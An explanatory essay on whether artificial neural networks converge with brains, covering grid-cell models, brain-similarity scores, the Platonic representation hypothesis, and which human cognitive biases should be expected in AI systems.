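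In a separate paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues compared the targets with real place cells. The theory assumes that place cells as a group represent every part of a space in the same way. Data from 320 recording sessions departed significantly from this assumption, which fits earlier evidence that place cells cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards. Sorscher and colleagues had suggested that the ring of negative values might appear in the inputs to place cells rather than in their firing. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such ring in published recordings of the voltage inside place cells either.

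Both sides accept that the targets matter a great deal. They still disagree, mostly about whether those targets are realistic and how much path integration contributes to the result. Either way, these networks are weak evidence of convergence. If the researchers knew what grid cells look like and chose a target that favours them, the network did not arrive at grid cells independently.

### When grid cells are the best solution

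Dorrell and Whittington's review is more favourable to path integration. In their response to the peer reviewers, they say they never found the sensitivity to parameters as damning as Schaeffer and colleagues did, since it may simply mean that the theory holds only for certain parameters. They object instead that, without path integration, targets with a negative ring produce two groups of lattices turned 30° from each other, whereas the lattices in a real module line up. Adding path integration makes the two groups line up.

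This gives path integration a role. The target can explain why a single unit has a hexagonal lattice, but not why a module consists of shifted copies of the same lattice. The corridor example suggests that a module has shifted copies because they let one rule for taking a step work everywhere.

The review also covers which code would be best under different conditions. Dorrell and Whittington searched directly for the best set of activity maps instead of training an ordinary recurrent network. They did not allow negative activity, and they fixed the overall amount of activity at each position.

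| Neurons and readout | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful neurons | Place cells | Place cells |
| Scarce neurons, linear readout | Place cells | One grid module |
| Scarce neurons, nonlinear readout | Cells that fire at several scattered places | Several grid modules |

With enough neurons, giving each position its own cell is simple and works well, whether or not the system has to track movement. When neurons are scarce, reusing them helps, but only if the system that reads the code can recognise combinations. In the search, "nonlinear" means that once two positions have clearly different codes, separating them further earns no more reward, so the code improves by separating positions that are still easy to confuse. A linear reward keeps increasing as the code further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart, so it doesn't lead to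 several modules.

Only two models, Dorrell and colleagues' own and one from Schaeffer and colleagues, have produced several properly aligned modules as the best solution. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks with this kind of reward and no place-cell targets. The leading critics of the earlier networks have therefore also found conditions under which grid cells emerge without anyone specifying them in the output.

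This supports a more limited version of the contravariance principle. Path integration alone allows many solutions. In the search, grids were the best solution only when neurons were also scarce and their activity couldn't be negative. Producing several modules also required a nonlinear readout. These are plausible features of brains, but theorists found this combination after years of trying to reproduce a pattern they already knew. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that does path integration without grid cells, and concludes that grid cells may have other functions and that other cells may be able to do path integration.

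The match with real grid cells is also incomplete. A peer reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's paper noted that cells within a real module vary slightly in spacing and orientation, and that the same cell fires more strongly at some points of its lattice than at others. In three dimensions, the regular lattice largely breaks down. Dorrell and Whittington think path integration can accommodate most of this, but they accept that the variation in firing strength has no obvious role yet.

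### Similar tuning, different steps

Even a perfect match in tuning would not show how a system updates its position. The leading account of how animals do this is a hand-designed model called a continuous attractor network. In the corridor, each cell in a module would have two partners, one most active when the animal moves left and the other when it moves right. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module excites both of its partners. If the animal moves right, the right-hand partner becomes more active, and its connections to cell 2 move the activity one cell along the ring.

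Conjunctive cells in the brain could play this role. They fire only when the animal is at one of their lattice points and facing a particular direction. Vollan and colleagues used spike timing to estimate how these cells connect to ordinary grid cells, and found the shifted pattern that the model predicts. Fruit flies track their heading with a similar circuit, arranged as a ring.

Standard trained networks seem to work differently. Some of their units are band cells, which are active along parallel stripes across the arena, so they indicate position in only one direction. Schøyen and colleagues, and later Pettersen and colleagues, found that these units appear to do path integration, and that the networks can still do it without their grid units.

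Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information through a path-integration network by removing connections between groups of units. Velocity signals go first to the band cells, which then work with the grid cells, and the grid cells output the location. Two groups of band cells each form a ring that tracks movement in a different direction, so the network in effect splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Combining stripes that run in different directions gives a lattice, which is the pattern the training target rewards.

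An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, its position estimates became much less accurate, while removing the least grid-like units did little harm. They concluded that the grid units were the core of the path integrator. But they left the connections to the output unchanged, so the network may still have tracked position internally even though its output was wrong. Retraining only those connections after removing the grid units would help distinguish these possibilities.

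Whether the steps count as different also depends on how finely one describes them, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. Sorscher and colleagues found that their trained network's activity moved over a doughnut-shaped surface, and that a velocity signal pushed it in the right direction. The same is true of the hand-designed model, but there the push comes from four distinct groups of units, each with connections shifted in its own direction. The trained network had no such groups, and the researchers could see the push only when they added up the effects of all the units.

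The finer description matters for predicting the effects of damage. If grid cells and their conjunctive partners update the position estimate in animals, losing them should disrupt path integration itself. In a network where band cells update the estimate, losing the grid units may affect only later processing. Someone who recorded only the hexagonal units in both systems would have no reason to expect this difference.

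Chu and colleagues propose that brains may also use band cells as the first stage. If so, brains and networks would share more of their procedure than most researchers now think. The measured connections between conjunctive and ordinary grid cells support the standard account for now, but Dorrell and Whittington list the mismatch as an unsolved puzzle. The models that produce several modules can't resolve it, because velocity changes their connections directly rather than through cells tuned to direction, which leaves no role for conjunctive cells.

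### Grid cells and JPEG compression

Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024) argue in *Brain-machine convergent evolution* that such parallels are informative precisely because brains and artificial networks differ so much. Critics often complain that the networks are too unlike brains to explain them. Simony and colleagues reply that if two very different systems have the same feature, it probably isn't a by-product of the details of either one and is more likely to reflect a function they share. Biologists reason the same way about the wings of birds and insects.

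Simony and colleagues apply this to grid cells by comparing them with JPEG, a common format for compressing photographs. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. It stores the weights roughly, especially those for fine detail, which makes the file much smaller and the picture slightly less accurate. Simony and colleagues show that grid cells can be modelled as a similar set of basic patterns, from which the brain could build approximate versions of other maps.

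Their general argument is sound when the two systems arrived at the feature independently. It is doubtful that many of the grid-cell networks did, and the differences between networks and brains don't strengthen the argument if a researcher's choice of target produced the similarity. JPEG is a better comparison in this respect, since its designers weren't trying to imitate the entorhinal cortex.

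However, the comparison suggests a function other than path integration, since a picture file doesn't track movement. Compression would explain why a brain might use repeating patterns, but on its own it doesn't easily explain the shifted copies within a module, and conjunctive cells would be even harder to explain. Grid cells could serve both purposes, as one of Dorrell and Whittington's peer reviewers suggested. Resemblance to a system with a known function can therefore suggest what grid cells do, but further evidence is needed to choose between the suggestions.

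### What carries over at each level

At the computational level, a path-integrating network and an animal both estimate position from a record of movements, so any trait that follows from this alone should appear in both. For example, both estimates should drift over a long journey unless landmarks correct them, because small errors in sensing movement add up. This would happen even in a network with no grid-like units. It is less clear whether the two systems compute position for the same reason, because engineers chose the network's objective, while the purpose of grid cells in animals is still debated.

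Shared representations at the algorithmic level would support more specific predictions. Suppose the animal in the corridor is at position 7 and its first module slips by one cell, changing the pair from (1, 3) to (2, 3). The new pair stands for position 11, so the slip moves the animal's estimate by four positions. The same slip in a row of place cells would move it by one. A system with several modules should therefore be prone to occasional large jumps in its estimate, unless something else corrects them. Most of the trained networks have only one module, so knowing that a network "has grid cells" is not enough to predict this kind of error.

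The evidence for convergence is weakest for the algorithm's steps, because conjunctive cells appear to do the updating in animals, while band cells appear to do it in standard networks. At the implementation level, we can't even tell from similar tuning whether the connections among grid cells excite or inhibit. Sorscher and colleagues note that both kinds of connection can produce networks that work in much the same way, although the connections among real grid cells seem to be purely inhibitory.

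Grid cells also provide little evidence about motivation. A network trained only for path integration estimates where it is, but it doesn't choose a destination. Even if its units matched a rat's grid cells exactly, the match would not show where the network would go if it could steer, or whether it would have any reason to go there.

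## What do large-scale comparisons of AI models with the brain show?

Neuroscientists knew about edge filters and grid cells before anyone looked for them in trained networks. Researchers can also look for convergence without choosing particular features in advance, by comparing all the activity in a network with recordings from a brain. They show the same pictures to both and put the results in two tables, with one row for each picture. Each column is a unit in the network's table, and a neuron or a small piece of a brain scan in the brain's. The columns of one table don't correspond to the columns of the other, so researchers need a score for how similar the tables are overall.

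### Three similarity scores

Linear predictivity is how well weighted sums of a network's units predict the activity of each neuron. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how Brain-Score, a public benchmark, measures it. Researchers fit the weights on some of the recordings, choose the layer of the network that fits best, and use that layer to predict the rest.

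Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network without predicting the activity of individual neurons. For each system, it measures how much the activity differs between every pair of pictures, then correlates the two lists of differences. If cats and dogs produce similar activity in a brain and trucks produce quite different activity, a network with the same pattern will score highly.

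Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how two systems arrange the pictures. In its linear form, after subtracting each unit's average activity, the score is:

CKA = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* are the two tables, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly units in one system vary together with units in the other, and the denominator corrects for how much each system varies on its own. The score is 1 if the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one system varies linearly with any unit in the other.

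These scores can conflict. Suppose the pictures show a mouse, an elephant, a thimble and a truck. System A has one unit that is +1 for animals and −1 for objects, and another that is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. System B has the same two units, but its animal unit responds three times as strongly. System C has only the animal unit.

| Systems | Linear prediction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
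| A and B | Perfect in both directions | 0.78 |
| B and C | B predicts C, but C can't predict B's size unit | 0.99 |
| A and C | A predicts C, but C can't predict A's size unit | 0.71 |

A and B carry the same information in different geometry. In A, the mouse is as far from the thimble as it is from the elephant, while in B it is three times as far from the thimble as from the elephant. B gets a higher CKA score than A when each is compared with C, which has no information about size, because the animal unit accounts for most of B's activity.

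The neuroscientist Alex Williams distinguishes the two kinds of score in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026). A high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, though the reverse may not be true. A high geometric score means that both systems organise the information in the same way. RSA and CKA are more similar than most researchers realise, and become equivalent if RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. Williams recommends reporting several scores, and compares them to the thickness of the kidney's inner region, which tracks how well a species can concentrate its urine. That measurement mattered to biologists because it helped them work out how the kidney does this.

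### 630 models and four people

*Alignment between Brains and AI*, by Guobin Shen and colleagues, compares 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received human-written captions of them. The researchers used a form of CKA to compare each model with 180 regions of the cortex. They defined a model's brain similarity as its average score in the nine best-matching regions (the top 5%), measured three-quarters of the way through the model's layers.

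Models that did better on standard tests were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The correlation measures how brain similarity varies with performance across models, so it could be 0.89 even if every model resembled the brain only slightly. Larger models also tend to perform better. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a poster on the same study, Shen, Zhao and colleagues report that controlling for model size reduces the correlations to 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision models.

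The researchers also followed some models through training. The vision models reached about 85% of their final brain similarity in the first fifth of training, while their accuracy rose more gradually. In statistical tests, earlier brain similarity helped to predict later performance in nine cases out of ten, while earlier performance helped to predict later brain similarity in three out of ten. The first version of the paper suggested that brainlike representations may be a necessary stepping stone to high performance. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning instead calls them an early-emerging correlate of learning. The second wording fits the evidence better, because brain similarity could precede and predict performance without contributing to it. For example, networks might learn the statistics of images early, as Chowers and Weiss found in first layers,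 and learn their tasks later.

Shen and colleagues describe several limitations. Brain scans are too slow to capture rapid changes in activity. Participants only looked at pictures, which reveals little about how they process language or reason. Some models may have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their performance. According to the conference abstract, the language results concern the meaning of visual scenes because the brain activity was a response to images.

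That last point applies to the figure of 0.89, which is not evidence that language models process sentences as people do. Part of the figure could also come from the models copying people, who wrote both the captions and most of the models' training text.

### Have better vision models become less brainlike?

Linsley and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about vision. They looked at how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late visual area involved in recognising objects. On Brain-Score, predictions improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have predicted the neurons less well. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks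 are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported this decline.

The researchers found the same reversal when they compared hundreds of models from a public library with different recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of each picture. EVA-02, a 2023 model that is more accurate than people on one version of ImageNet, matched the neurons only about as well as a small network from 2019.

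One possible reason is that the newer networks rely on different parts of the image than people do. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less closely, and some used backgrounds or watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts as people, the match with neurons improved too. A network can therefore be highly accurate with or without using the brain's solution.

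It is unclear how this fits with the positive correlation of 0.53, especially since both groups took their vision models from the same library. The results may differ because one group compared the models with human brain scans using CKA, while the other compared them with recordings of monkey neurons using linear prediction. A positive correlation across 594 models could also hide a decline among the most accurate ones. The straight line and logarithmic curve that Shen and colleagues fitted to their results could not show such a decline, because neither can rise and then fall. Fitting the most accurate models separately would be a simple check.

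Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, expects brain similarity to stop correlating with ability once AI systems surpass people, because the brain will no longer be the best example to imitate. The essay's main example is a move that helped the Go program AlphaGo win in 2016 and that almost no human player would have made. However, the move is an example of unusual behaviour, which can come from familiar representations.

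### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". If so, brains might be converging on the same representation.

The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models had more matches with vision models, but the overlap was still small. For one typical pair of models it was 13.5%, or between one and two matches out of ten, compared with about 1% by chance.

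*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One such score, CKA, rises between unrelated systems as the number of units per layer grows relative to the number of pictures. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which means the best of 768 comparisons if the models have 24 and 32 layers.

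Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If *s* is the real score and *c* is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if that is negative. A real score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. Both biases can also affect brain comparisons, though they should be smaller in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which used about 25,000 brain responses per person and compared all models at the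 same relative depth.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the shared neighbours show only a coarse likeness. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models in the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models remained at 35% to 62%. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours compared stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew.

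They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones had stopped becoming more similar to vision models as they improved at reasoning and general knowledge. The similarity did partly keep rising with scores on tests closer to predicting text. Longer captions also increased the similarity, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

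Two later papers dispute what these tests have measured. One of them, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable models had more links in common, even after calibration, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods if distances are ignored.

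Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links just join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little new evidence. They also show that the drop Koepke and colleagues reported is at least partly due to the size of the collection, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger one. When they compared models at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best layers, calibrated CKA still rose with language model size. They consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

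Supporters of the hypothesis are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including for the human brain, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. There is good evidence that capable models represent the same things as broadly alike, but much less evidence that they share a single detailed representation of the world. The agreement between vision and language models also depends on what people chose to mention when they wrote the captions.

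### Similar representations, different functions

A high score would reveal more about a system if similar representations always went with similar functions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that they need not, using networks simple enough to analyse completely. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer multiplies the input *x* by a table of weights *W*<sub>1</sub>, and the second multiplies the result by *W*<sub>2</sub>. One can multiply the first table by any invertible matrix *G* and undo this in the second:

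*W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* = (*W*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sup>−1</sup>)(*GW*<sub>1</sub>)*x*

Two networks can give the same output for every input even if the activity between their layers has a quite different geometry. For example, system B gives all the same answers as system A if its next layer divides the animal unit by three. Conversely, two copies of A could pass identical activity to different second layers, one that sorts animals from objects and one that sorts large things from small. Their CKA score would be 1, although they do different jobs. Braun, Grant and Saxe found that networks have much less freedom in how they represent a task if they must keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed. Connections in brains fluctuate, which is some reason to expect brains to have less freedom too.

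*Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) describes how networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and tend to favour simple ones that a weighted sum can pick out. A network that performs both an easy task and a harder one can therefore look very similar to a network that performs only the easy one. The two networks do share some computations, but their similarity can conceal a feature that matters a great deal to behaviour, and researchers may need to know what to look for to find it.

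Similarity can also vary between stages of processing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that the models encode questions similarly but work out answers differently.

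Both numbers need careful interpretation. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score may therefore reflect architecture more than learning, as it did for some of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' recurrent networks. The models also divide text into different vocabularies, so their last layers have to prepare different sets of possible outputs. This could lower the later score even if the reasoning were the same.

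A direct way to test similarity scores is to use them where the right answer is known. In 2023, Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung replaced brain recordings with activity from artificial networks whose architecture they knew, and checked whether linear prediction and CKA could identify the correct architecture from several candidates. The scores identified it in some cases but not in others, and the results depended considerably on the images used. The problem is harder with a real brain, because probably none of the candidates is correct.

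### Language models and human language

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to about 25 commentaries on an earlier article, in which they argued that language models can teach linguists something about human language. In two of the commentaries, Resnik and, separately, Nair and Phillips use Marr's levels to argue that a model's match with human behaviour at the computational level doesn't by itself justify conclusions about the algorithm or its implementation. Nair and Phillips accept that language models are useful for predicting which sentences people will find difficult, but they distinguish this from finding out what mental computations people perform at each step of a sentence.

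Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Resnik also doubts that the contravariance principle applies, since part of the difficulty of language is that it breaks down into very different subproblems. One problem can have two solutions, as when sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins find it by echolocation.

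Futrell and Mahowald answer that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning largely together, so language is more like vision than Resnik allows. They cite experiments in which researchers found grammatical structures inside language models and altered them to see what changed. They accept that convergence may not happen even if it is possible, and that researchers should state which level a claim is about. But they would still want to study the aliens, just as a dolphin scientist would learn a lot from a shark about what catching prey does and doesn't require.

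This is a good defence of studying language models, but it holds whether or not they have converged with people. The shark is instructive partly because it differs from the dolphin. Applying findings about one system to another requires more. Both animals use their senses to catch fish, but a noise that jams a dolphin's echolocation gives no reason to expect trouble for a shark's electrical sense. Showing that people process language in a unified way would not be enough either, because a language model could also do so and still follow different steps.

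### What the scores leave open

Similarity scores cover only one of the two parts of the algorithmic level, the representations. They compare what information each system carries and how it arranges that information. They don't measure the steps that produce a representation or how the system uses it.

Even to show that two systems represent the same thing, researchers need more than a similarity score. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a guard robot sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox at dusk. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how activity varies with the input can't solve it. The paper recommends also looking at the system's task. If the robot's job is to let dogs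 in and keep foxes out, then letting in a fox is a mistake, which supports the view that the pattern represents dogs.

An AI system could also have the same concepts as people without having the same goals. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that overlapping representations could make it easier to translate human values into terms an AI system uses. That would help people specify a goal for the system, but it would not ensure that the system has that goal.

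## Which level must match for a human bias to be expected in AI?

Psychologists explain some human biases as by-products of good inference from uncertain evidence, others as the result of a mental procedure that stops early, and others as effects of the state of the body. Under the transfer condition, an AI has to share whatever causes the bias, so the level that must match depends on the bias.

### Biases from good inference

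A faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this illusion and several others as the result of good inference. Its approach is close to rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. In a rational analysis, researchers start from a person's goal, surroundings and computational limits, work out the best response, and compare it with what people do. Rational analysis belongs mainly at Marr's computational level.

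Weiss and colleagues assume that the eye's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The second assumption is what statisticians call a prior, an expectation held before seeing the evidence. A faint pattern gives a less reliable measurement, so the best guess of its speed relies more on the prior and is lower.

The simplest case is movement along a line. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance *P*, and the noise is a bell curve with variance *N*. The best estimate is then:

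estimate = measured velocity × *P* / (*P* + *N*)

This shrinkage formula pulls every measurement towards zero. If *P* and *N* are both 1, the estimate is half the measured value. If the noise variance rises to 4, the estimate is a fifth of the measured value, so a measurement of 10 becomes an estimate of 2. The estimates are biased, but they are more accurate on average than the raw measurements. With a noise variance of 4, the average squared error is 4 without shrinkage and 0.8 with it.

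The full model combines measurements from across the image and has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. It correctly predicts that a thin, faint rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally, while a fat one seems to move horizontally even when it is faint. No value of the adjustable number would reverse this prediction. The model is less accurate about how much a faint pattern seems to slow down, unless it also accounts for how the eye responds to contrast.

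For an AI to share this bias, it needs the same problem, a similar prior and similar noise. Suppose the noise variance is 4 for both a person and an AI, but the person has a prior variance of 1 and the AI, which learned from motor racing, has a prior variance of 16. The person will keep 20% of the measured value and the AI will keep 80%. An AI with the person's prior but a camera with a noise variance of only 0.1 will keep 91%. The procedure doesn't matter much, because any procedure that gets close to the best estimate will have nearly the same bias. A match at the computational level is enough, provided the description of the problem includes the prior and the noise.

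### A network with the same illusion

Weiss and colleagues assumed, without direct evidence, that people have a prior for slow speeds, and showed that this prior explained the illusions. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, tested the idea with MotionNet, a small network trained to classify the speed and direction of moving patches of photographs. All eight speeds were equally common in training, so the training data did not favor slow speeds. The network's speed estimates were still lower for faint patterns, as people's are.

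The researchers traced this to the photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a slowly moving patch changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one crosses more of the scene and varies more. Low contrast is therefore a clue that something is moving slowly. When the researchers altered the training images so that slow movement went with high contrast, networks trained on them judged faint patterns to be faster. Networks trained mostly on fast movement, with the images otherwise unchanged, still showed the usual illusion.

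They also tested eight people. If people have a general prior for slow speeds, anything that makes speed harder to judge should make movement seem slower. Making the speed fluctuate reduced the reliability of people's judgments more than lowering the contrast did, but it didn't clearly make the movement seem slower. Eight people is a small sample, though. The average speed people encounter may also still have some effect, because people who practise with mostly fast-moving patterns gradually come to expect higher speeds.

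Both explanations are at the computational level, and Rideaux and Welchman accept that theirs also fits a Bayesian framework with a different source for the prior. But the two explanations predict the illusion in different AI systems. If the cause is a prior for slow speeds, a network trained with all speeds equally common should lack the illusion. If the cause is the link between speed and contrast, any system that learns to judge speed from ordinary images may have it. To predict whether an AI system will share a bias that comes from good inference, one therefore has to know which facts about the world the inference relies on.

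MotionNet is good evidence that an AI can develop a human bias without copying it from people. Its training used no human judgments, since a computer moved the photographs and supplied the correct speeds. Its designers based its layout loosely on the visual system, but they could make the illusion appear or reverse by changing only the images.

### Biases from a limited procedure

People who are asked whether a jar holds more or fewer than 80 sweets, and then asked to guess the number, tend to guess closer to 80 than they otherwise would, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate, but stop too soon.

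Suppose the person would say 40 if they had unlimited time, and each step of adjustment closes half the remaining gap. They start at 80, move to 60 and then to 50, which leaves 25% of the original gap. After ten steps, about 0.1% remains, and the estimate is 40.04.

Resource-rational analysis asks which procedure a sensible agent would use if thinking takes effort. Because it applies the idea of a best solution to the steps themselves, it blurs the line between the computational and algorithmic levels, as Ku and colleagues point out. In the example, suppose the effort of each step is as bad as an error of four sweets. The first three steps are worth taking because they reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5, but the fourth would reduce it by only 2.5. The person should therefore stop at 45, even though this leaves a predictable bias.

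Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues explained anchoring in this way. *Pause before action* describes their model as one in which a person repeatedly considers small changes to the current estimate and accepts or rejects each at random, with more probable values more likely to be accepted. In 2018 they reported that people adjusted further when errors carried a high penalty and less when taking time did. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which stopping early can produce different biases, depending on where the process starts. Starting from an outside number produces anchoring, while starting from the person's own previous belief produces a tendency to repeat it.

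An AI needs both a procedure and a budget similar to a person's to share a bias of this kind. If a step is worthwhile for an AI whenever it reduces the error by more than a hundredth of a sweet, the AI should take eleven steps, which leaves an error of about 0.02 sweets. It would use the same algorithm as the person, but its bias would be too small to notice. An AI that works out the answer without starting from the anchor would not have the bias on any budget.

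There is some evidence that budgets matter for language models. Ku and colleagues report that models' choices between gambles were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities, but became almost completely rational when the models wrote out their reasoning first. But more thinking makes people worse at recognising faces, learning artificial grammars and learning categories with exceptions, and it has made AI models worse at similar tasks.

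Researchers also dispute whether stopping early explains anchoring. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard task, and others in which anchors worked even when people saw them too briefly to notice. If adjustment takes effort, people with more mental capacity should be less prone to anchoring, but *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct relationship with cognitive ability. A rival theory is that thinking about the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, such as how large the jar looks. If so, a bigger budget might not make an AI much less prone to anchoring, and the AI would need to share our memory's way of working by association for the bias to be expected.

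### Human limits and AI limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) applies similar reasoning to the mind as a whole. He argues that three limits shape human intelligence: people have little time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain.

A person learns everything from less than a million hours of experience, so people need strong expectations that let them learn from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion pieces of text. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking continuously would need more than 5,000 years to produce that many words. People also have limited computing power, so they tend to break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, using memorised sequences and intermediate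 goals such as completing one side. A computer with an enormous table of solutions needs at most 20 moves and doesn't need such goals. Teaching and language are valuable to people because their communication is limited, whereas engineers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another.

Griffiths concludes that we should expect AI systems to share these features of human intelligence only when they face the same limits. For example, a program that has to adapt to each new user must learn from few examples, so it may need humanlike expectations. The same reasoning applies to biases that come from these limits. AI systems have limits too, such as the computation needed for each word they generate, but these may lead to different shortcuts.

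### Biases from the body

People who are tired or hungry may judge differently from people who are rested and fed. A language model has no counterpart to most such physical causes. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so answering the same question in a thousand separate conversations doesn't tire it. A model may do worse towards the end of a very long conversation, but the remedy is to start a new one, since waiting overnight has no effect. If a model's answers become careless when a prompt says it is three in the morning, the likely cause is text about tired people in its training data.

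Bodily causes can also work through a mental procedure. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an earlier experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less from an anchor and so showed more bias. If that is right, fatigue leaves people fewer resources for adjustment, and an AI that uses the same procedure might show the same bias when its computation is limited, even though it doesn't get tired. But in the paper's own experiment, people who were woken during the night were groggy, and this did not increase anchoring. This is another reason to doubt that adjustment is the whole explanation.

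### Language models and likely text

Language models have biases of their own. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the training objective that models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters and with improbable coded messages confirmed this.

When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it wasn't. It did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When asked to decode a message by shifting each letter back 12 places, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over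 100 times more common in internet text.

The preference for likely answers looks like a bias that good inference would produce. Suppose a coded message ends in "owl", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that position. If a model's decoding of the letters favours "owl" by 10 to 1, the best guess is "own", by 100 to 1. If the decoding favours "owl" by a million to 1, the best guess is "owl", by 1,000 to 1. This is the discrete version of shrinkage, with the probability of the text as the prior and unreliable decoding as the noise.

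People also rely on what sentences usually say when they read. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people share most of the effects they found in models, but to a lesser degree, though they didn't test people on the same tasks. Someone who decodes a message with pencil and paper can check every letter, so there is little noise and little reason to rely on what sentences usually say. People and models may therefore make the same kind of inference but differ in how much they need it.

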